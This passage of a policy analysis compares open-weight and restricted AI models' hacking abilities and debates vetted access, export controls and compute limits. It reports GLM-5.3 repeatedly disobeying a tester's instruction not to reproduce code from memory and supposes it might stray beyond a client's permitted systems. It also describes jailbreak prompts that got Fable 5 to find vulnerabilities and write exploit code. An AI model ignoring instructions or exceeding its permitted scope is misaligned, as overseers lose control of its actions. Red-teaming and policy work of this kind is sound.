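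Developers' own figures call for particular caution. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier in April. CAISI put it about eight months behind across five subjects, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which weren't public.

### Equal success in realistic attacks

Besides writing an exploit, an attacker has to navigate the network, steal passwords and recover when something fails. AISI tests these skills with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

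With the same limit on how much text the models could process, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

With only ten runs, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. If the true rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker would need about 12 runs to match the best closed model's 70% chance of success in a single run. In the simulation, failed attempts don't set the attacker back, because nobody is defending the network and alarms have no consequences. In a real company, 11 failed break-ins might alert the security staff.

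GLM-5.3 also did better than earlier open models at carrying out whole attacks. Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing in one of Irregular's test suites, according to the firm's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Nearly matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits therefore doesn't make it equal at whole attacks.

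### Equal success for the same money

Attackers have budgets, and on easy tasks the open models are already better value. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. The prices are the developers' own:

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model of similar ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

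An independent test of attacks on practice websites found a similar gap in cost. One round cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Claude Opus 4.7, according to Dual Use's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*.

A cheap model can also make up for some weakness by running longer. In tests by Lyptus Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens (fragments of text) to work with, and 10.5-hour tasks when it had ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 71 times for the $85 that one long run with Opus 4.5 cost on AISI's simulated network.

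But repeated runs help only if the cheaper model has some chance of success. If V4 Pro gets stuck at the same step every time, 71 runs are no better than one. AISI's cost comparison also covers only tasks that both models always solved, so it leaves out the hardest ones. Open models are therefore cheaper for routine work, but their lower price doesn't help with tasks that only the strongest model can solve.

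GLM-5.3 may have extended this advantage to harder work. Le Fil IA, relaying Anthropic's findings, reported that the model's smaller Flash version built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

### The lag in months

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as the age of the closed model that a new open one has just matched. AISI measured the gap on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need more than ten years' experience. The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index, which it explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses that index to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models.

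| Source | Open model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models in general | Length of task completed | 5.7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

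The estimates of 4 to 7 months are fairly consistent, given how different the tests are, and shorter than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to its network results because it has fewer of those tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimates open models because it didn't tune its setup to them.

Epoch AI's figure doesn't fit well with Anthropic's. Counting back 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. On a broad index, GLM-5.3 therefore seems roughly level with the models that came just before Mythos Preview, although it nearly equals Mythos Preview on the exploit test Anthropic ran.

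How long the best restricted model will stay ahead of open models matters more to defenders than the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. *How far behind are open models?* calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. They can differ when progress is uneven. Open models matched Mythos Preview at exploit writing in less than five months, although Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend and it would have been reasonable to expect an unusually long lag. If the usual lag applies to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027.

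### The forecast of 6 to 12 months

On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 was the first such model without meaningful safeguards, and it arrived about three months before the earliest date Anthropic had given.

The forecast could still be right about "many" companies. Two other open models also advanced quickly in the autumn. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, while the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. These are a competitor's figures, and Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. Even GLM-5.3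 is a doubtful match by the stricter standard of success in whole attacks, but the forecast has until June 2027 to come true.

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of about 140 days, rather than the 240 that the forecast implied, and organizations that joined in June had less than 90. In that case, the premise that no comparable model exists outside the program stopped being true for Mythos Preview in under five months. The premise probably still holds for GPT-6 Cyber.

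### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a huge number of prompts and training its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't get the stronger model's weights, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to solve the problems.

Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. In April, the White House complained of secret distillation campaigns but argued that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this gap may explain why K3 does well on general benchmarks but falls short on difficult exploits. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes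 that such models are always weaker, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

Account controls slow distillation by making it hard to collect enough answers. A company that wanted ten million answers would need 2,000 accounts if the developer closed each one after 5,000 answers. Opening that many is manageable with disposable accounts but much harder with verified ones. Fable 5's safeguards also send suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so the copier collects answers from a weaker model.

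These controls probably kept Z.ai from collecting many of Mythos Preview's exploits, since only about 200 organizations had access to Anthropic's restricted models. Yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. A rival can learn from other models' public answers or do its own security training, and much cyber skill comes with general programming skill. Protecting a restricted model's answers is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop others from developing the same ability.

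### What restrictions still achieve

Supporters of vetted access can accept all of this and reply that a few months are still useful. This is a good reply for software that defenders can fix within that time, and it supports the stopgap claim. But as the lag shrinks, defenders can fix less software in time.

They can also reply that the newest ability matters most. In OpenAI's Linux runs, a stronger model found many flaws that earlier ones had missed, and someone with an older open model would probably miss many of them too. A program that keeps the newest model from criminals therefore protects against some attacks even after criminals have an open model as capable as last spring's.

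The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this emphasis is wrong. He thinks most cybercriminals aren't held back by any single task and would gain more from a private AI agent that is good enough to help with all of them. The attack on print-management software, which needed only a cheap open-weight model, supports his view. His argument is strongest for ordinary crime, since a spy trying to break into a well-defended ministry may still need a flaw that only the best model can find.

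By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blanco's summary of an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attack with a private copy leaves no record at an AI company to show which model was used.

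Open models also help defenders whom the access programs turn away. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and open-source developers rather than stay under the control of a few closed-model companies. Because users can run open models privately, a bank that can't let Anthropic store its traffic for 30 days could scan its code with GLM-5.3 instead. Users can also adapt an open model to unusual software, and no company can withdraw it halfway through a project.

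This benefit is real, but a defender has to supervise the model closely. When Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway to reach the right answer. It might also ignore a tester's instruction to stay out of a client's other systems.

### Rules for releasing weights

Governments could try to lengthen the lag by regulating what developers publish. Chinese companies have voluntarily tried some milder measures, and the results of those measures give an idea of what regulation could achieve.

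Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3 and let vetted security partners evaluate it during that time, which made the wait a very short access program. Two weeks is about the average time maintainers took to patch the serious flaws they had fixed by May, so it leaves no time for users to install the patches. A longer wait would give defenders a longer head start. But a company that waits six months while its competitors publish may lose its users, so few companies are likely to do this unless a rule binds all of them.

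**Removing cyber training data.** *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot left hacking-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, against 81% for the version it planned to publish. Leaving the material out therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57-point improvement over Kimi K3. The rest of the improvement presumably came from better general programming skills, which Moonshot deliberately kept, or from material its filter missed. Someone with the weights could also add the missing training later. The measure kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model on the test, which is all Moonshot had promised, but it didn't make the model safe to give to criminals.

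Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires some large companies that host the model for others to sign a separate agreement but exempts internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A government could require hosting companies to check their customers, which would deny criminals the most convenient way to use these models. This wouldn't stop criminals who run the model themselves and ignore the license.

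A legal ban on publishing models above a certain level of cyber skill would go further. Regulators would have to test each model with its refusals removed, because attackers can remove them. They would also have to decide which test counts, because a model like GLM-5.3 could exceed the limit on exploit writing but not on network attacks.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models all come from China. An American ban on publishing weights would leave them available and mostly stop American companies from offering alternatives. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal could matter a great deal if officials applied it to general-purpose models that can write exploits, but if they applied it only to specialized hacking tools, Z.ai could still publish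 a successor to GLM-5.3.

If both China and the United States enforced a ban, open models might fall further behind the restricted ones. Developers in other countries would still need monitoring, and there would be more of them every year, for the reason Toner gives. The ban would also apply only to future models, because people around the world already have copies of GLM-5.3.

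## Who decides on access, and who is left out

A developer can switch off a hosted model for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. A government can also force the developer to switch off a hosted model, as the US government did in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable on June 9, and officials did not object. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and made it identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

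Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

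On June 12 officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone, including Americans.

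Anthropic shut out Americans because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The identity checks it uses for vetted users wouldn't have been enough to tell whom the order covered, because a driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship, and the holder of a foreign passport may be a lawful US resident, who was exempt. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

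The government first eased its restrictions by dropping the nationality test for organizations it trusted. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their employees of any nationality. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. A developer can check who employs a user much more easily than it can check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

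### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Officials feared Fable's hacking abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly when he refused. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

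The government had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of users. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. It suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other news accounts named a company, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

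In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it knew of no harmful result and that no developer could prevent every jailbreak of this kind. It argued that if one were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release any new frontier model.

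Anthropic's own later tests supported its position on this point. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and also thought the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise describes the abilities in the report as nothing new.

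A better argument for the government is that the next jailbreak might have been worse. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that attackers would soon get at Fable's dangerous abilities. Their fear was plausible, because British government testers had needed only hours to get answers to single questions about exploiting vulnerabilities. But with a 90-minute deadline, Anthropic only had time to switch the models off. The classifier that now blocks Amazon's method wasn't ready until more than two weeks later.

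### A standard that nobody had written down

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains twelve questions, including whether unrestricted models had the same ability, who had tested Fable, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. An administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the government. This gave other developers a rough idea of the threshold, but no test they could run in advance.

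Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a license to export something. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

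The legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a regulation about the military intelligence services of a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted the citizens of every foreign country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called a worldwide license requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The second weakness concerns the difference between using a model and having a copy of it. Vetted access depends on this difference. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the weights, so the developer has released nothing. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign company can use distillation to extract some of a model's abilities from its answers.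 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on June 23. If a court accepted the customer's argument, the government would lose its quickest way of stopping a hosted model, although it could still control exports of the weights.

Commerce withdrew the license requirement on June 30, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

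### The terms of the settlement

Besides the new classifier, Anthropic made four commitments. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to officials. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. It has since proposed a scale of jailbreak severity for that standard. It also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

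These terms should make another surprise less likely, because officials will have tested the next model before the public gets it, but they don't limit what the government can do if it is still worried. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

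The suspension affected some defenders more than others. It did not cover Anthropic's other models, so partners still using the older Mythos Preview could presumably continue. OpenAI's vetted users even gained access to a more capable and more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Defenders who relied only on Mythos 5 had to wait at least two weeks. Those abroad waited longer, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners. A security team that depends on a restricted model therefore needs a second supplier.

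### The June order and memorandum

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that was supposed to settle how the government deals with such models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can volunteer to choose those partners with officials.

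This arrangement can delay defenders' access. A 30-day wait for government testing would have used up about a fifth of the roughly 140 days that Glasswing's first partners had before GLM-5.3 came out, unless it overlapped with Anthropic's own testing.

The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models. Lutnick relied on export law, so his license requirement didn't formally contradict the order, but it meant developers could not count on the voluntary route. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

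The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, concerns the government's own use of AI. In it, Trump told agencies to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system their staff depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

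Vetted access depends on the developer being able to cut off a user who breaks the rules. Under the memorandum, a developer that sells to the military or the intelligence agencies would give up the power to cut them off. Within a month, the US government claimed the right to keep the models it buys running even if the developer objects, and took Anthropic's newest models away from everyone else in an evening. Its allies had no say in either decision. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet Lutnick's order excluded British users along with all other non-Americans.

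### Proposals for law

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases and would apply equally to all frontier developers. On October 21 OpenAI proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI also wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. It cites the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents were running with reduced safeguards.

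Including hosting companies is useful because some of them offer open-weight models to anyone who pays. But a duty to secure a system doesn't require a company to check its users, and neither duty would give rejected applicants a right to appeal. A statute on access would have to cover both user checks and appeals. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, though he also told Congress that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

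### Defenders outside the first lists

After Mythos Preview appeared, organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes the result as a new center of power, in which two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. They also decide which security vendors can build products on those tools, and they profit from selling access. Even a developer acting in good faith will mostly pick large technology companies in its own country if it picks the partners it knows best.

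Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial companies, and that the 40 or so that followed were American software companies. One reason to choose them is that fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects users everywhere, including foreign banks. But nobody scans the programs that a foreign bank wrote for itself, and an attacker with a similar model could look there first. The June expansion added organizations from 15 countries but still left out most of the world.

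**Defenders without approval.** After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team needed to quickly analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to help because the work required pasting in attack commands and exploit code. The team instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and would gain from wider access, but the account comes from Hugging Face's own disclosure.

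Even Anthropic's current two-day approval target for its lowest tier would have been too slow for Hugging Face, because an intruder can do the damage in an afternoon. Defenders therefore have to get approval before an attack, and small organizations without security staff are the least likely to think of doing so.

Independent researchers had to wait until October to apply for Mythos, and as individuals they still can't apply for either company's exploit-writing tiers. This handicaps them, because a working exploit is often the best way to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious.

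Open-source maintainers did better with OpenAI than with Anthropic. OpenAI included open-source security teams among the first organizations it announced in April, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The Linux Foundation was a launch partner at Anthropic, but most maintainers first encountered Mythos when they had to deal with reports that came from it.

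In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes opening hosted models to almost everyone and relying on monitoring. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He also expects attackers to avoid hosted models because developers monitor their use. His argument about defenders' advantages is persuasive for well-staffed companies. But it is doubtful that attackers will stay away, since Anthropic caught both the Russian spies and the Changsha group using its hosted models for serious attacks. His policy would also give up the delay that lets slow defenders, such as water utilities, catch up.

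### How the companies answer

OpenAI agrees with much of the complaint. In April, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), it argued against restricting cyber models to a small group of approved partners. It also announced that it was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It then opened the program to vetted government offices at every level, including towns. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN in a story carried by KEYT that OpenAI shouldn't be among "the sole determinants of who gets access".

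A source told Axios that government offices go through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). OpenAI had briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* noted that OpenAI's plan mentioned "the US and its allies" but did not specify which governments could join. A government outside the Five Eyes can't tell from the plan whether it is worth applying.

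*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI is adding its models to security companies' products and services for defenders who can't run a model themselves. OpenAI's $1 billion in credits would pay for about 830 searches the size of its Linux run, but not for installing the fixes.

Anthropic published the requirements for its October tiers, so an established testing firm can work out in advance whether it qualifies. Together with OpenAI's expansion, this largely answers the criticism that only a privileged few can get access.

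Each company writes its own criteria for access, applies them and hears any complaints, though Anthropic shares decisions on its highest tier with the US government. Without having to admit more users, the companies could let outsiders check for favoritism by publishing acceptance rates by country and type of applicant, and by sending disputed rejections to an independent panel.

### Could countries agree on access rules?

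At the G7 summit in France on June 17, while Anthropic's newest models were still offline, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Allies could start by recognizing each other's vetting. For example, South Korea would check Korean companies against shared criteria, and American developers would accept the result. A Korean agency is much better placed than Anthropic to know who owns a Korean telecommunications company. But the United States would have to accept some decisions it disliked, and its reaction to Anthropic's partner list suggests it would want a veto.

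An agreement between the United States and China is harder but not absurd, since ransomware gangs harm both. The two countries could require their developers to check users before giving them models that write exploits, to keep records of use, and to hold back the weights of such models. Inspectors could check some of this quite well:

| Rule | What an inspector could do | What the inspector could miss |
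|---|---|---|
| Check every vetted user | Compare a random sample of files with public registries, apply with false papers | A spy with genuine papers |
| Restrict the public version | Send test requests from ordinary accounts | A new jailbreak |
| Monitor use | Stage a harmless attack and see whether the developer notices | Use on servers the developer hasn't declared |
| Keep the weights private | Inspect the declared servers | A secret copy elsewhere |

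Checking a random sample of user files is a good way to detect careless vetting. Suppose a program has approved 5,000 users, 1% of them without proper evidence. An inspector who checks 300 files at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file (1 − 0.99^300). But if the only bad file belongs to a spy, the sample has a 6% chance of including it, and the spy's papers would probably pass inspection.

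A developer could publish a hash of each day's usage log, as Anthropic does for the flaws it finds, so that an inspector could later check whether anyone had altered the log. Letting the inspector read the log is riskier, because it contains defenders' source code and unfixed flaws. American and Chinese companies would object equally strongly to inspectors from each other's country. Inspectors from a neutral country, or software that reveals only the answers to a few agreed questions about the log, could reduce the risk.

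A secret copy is the hardest violation to detect, because a government could run a model the size of GLM-5.3 on a single server, which inspectors would have little hope of finding. The US government is also unlikely to let inspectors cut off its own agencies, since it has ordered that no company may do so. Any agreement both countries could accept would therefore mostly govern how companies treat private customers, and would leave the two countries' intelligence agencies and militaries free to use the same models against each other.

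## What a compute limit would do about the same risk

Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 of the specialized chips called GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The finished model can run on a few GPUs in one server, so inspectors who would never find a secret copy might well find the data center that trained it. A compute limit relies on this difference. It would forbid developers to train the most capable models, so that nobody has to decide who may use them.

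### Stopping a model before it exists

A compute limit would keep models above it from being trained, so nobody could jailbreak them. It would also cover three cases that an access program can't: someone stealing a model's weights, a company publishing them, and a government building its own model, provided the country has joined the agreement. Errors in identity checks wouldn't matter, because neither honest testers nor spies would have the model.

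Control becomes much harder once the model exists. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted a model. The weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. A government that had deleted every copy couldn't convince a rival that it had, so both governments would have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model.

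A compute limit would also help cybersecurity because defenders would no longer need a new head start for each stronger generation of models. Models could find a long but finite list of flaws in existing software, and maintainers could work through it.

### Bans, and thresholds that only bring duties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) sets out a detailed draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the run. The limit is strict by current standards, since the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

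Most of the draft concerns enforcement. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The coalition would sanction violators, and in the extreme case members could disrupt a violator's project. People could still use existing models.

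Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because they fear it would escape human control. Less hacking would be a side benefit. They also consider whether defenders could adapt instead. They accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical infrastructure, but expect a period in which AI can attack it before AI has helped to secure it. They admit that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist.

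The thresholds governments have adopted are much weaker. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts by default as posing "systemic risk". Its developer may still train and sell it, but has extra duties. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required only reports to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

| Rule | FLOP | What happens above this amount |
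|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10^22 | Developer needs approval, inspectors monitor the run |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 | Developer had to report to the government |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10^24 | Nobody may train the model |

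In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds*, because regulators can measure it and can estimate it before training begins. But they thought it too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, as smaller models outperform larger ones. Both objections count more against a ban than against a duty to test, because a ban that covers a harmless model keeps everyone from using it, while a duty to test only gives the developer some unnecessary work.

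### How well compute predicts hacking skill

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards success. A limit on total training compute would count the compute used in that phase, but the total doesn't show whether the developer used it to train the model to write exploits or to do something unrelated.

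Training data also matters. Moonshot lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit score by leaving out hacking material, a change that would hardly show in a FLOP count. Model size is also a poor guide, since GLM-5.3 has about a ninth as many weights as Kimi K3 and is much better at writing exploits.

Hacking and ordinary programming skills overlap so much that a compute limit low enough to prevent models from writing good exploits would probably prevent better programming assistants too, at a large economic cost. But a small model trained only to find and exploit software flaws might stay under the limit. The monitored range in the MIRI draft partly addresses this, because inspectors would see what developers were training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

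Users can also get more from a finished model by letting it work for longer, as the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex showed, and a training limit doesn't restrict this. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of such use may need large clusters that a treaty would already monitor. This is less reassuring for hacking, because an attacker can divide the search among many small machines.

The most serious gap in a compute limit is that it would not remove existing models. A limit adopted tomorrow would leave GLM-5.3 on every computer that already has a copy. It could keep attackers from getting a better model, but it would do nothing about attacks that a model like GLM-5.3 can support.

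### How long a fixed limit holds

Suppose a hacking ability takes C FLOP to train today, the limit is L, and better methods divide the requirement by k every year. After t years a developer needs C/k^t. The limit stops working when this falls to L, which happens after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(k) years.

If the ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today, the limit is 10^25, and the compute needed falls by a factor of k = 3 each year, then a model trained within the limit could reach the ability after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. The 10^26 figure is illustrative, since the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use.

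k is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of roughly 2 to 6, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a newer best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that k is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate here, with 60 from a weighted average and 16 from the median.

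| Estimate | k | Limit of 10^25 holds for | Limit of 10^24 holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| MIRI's median | 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

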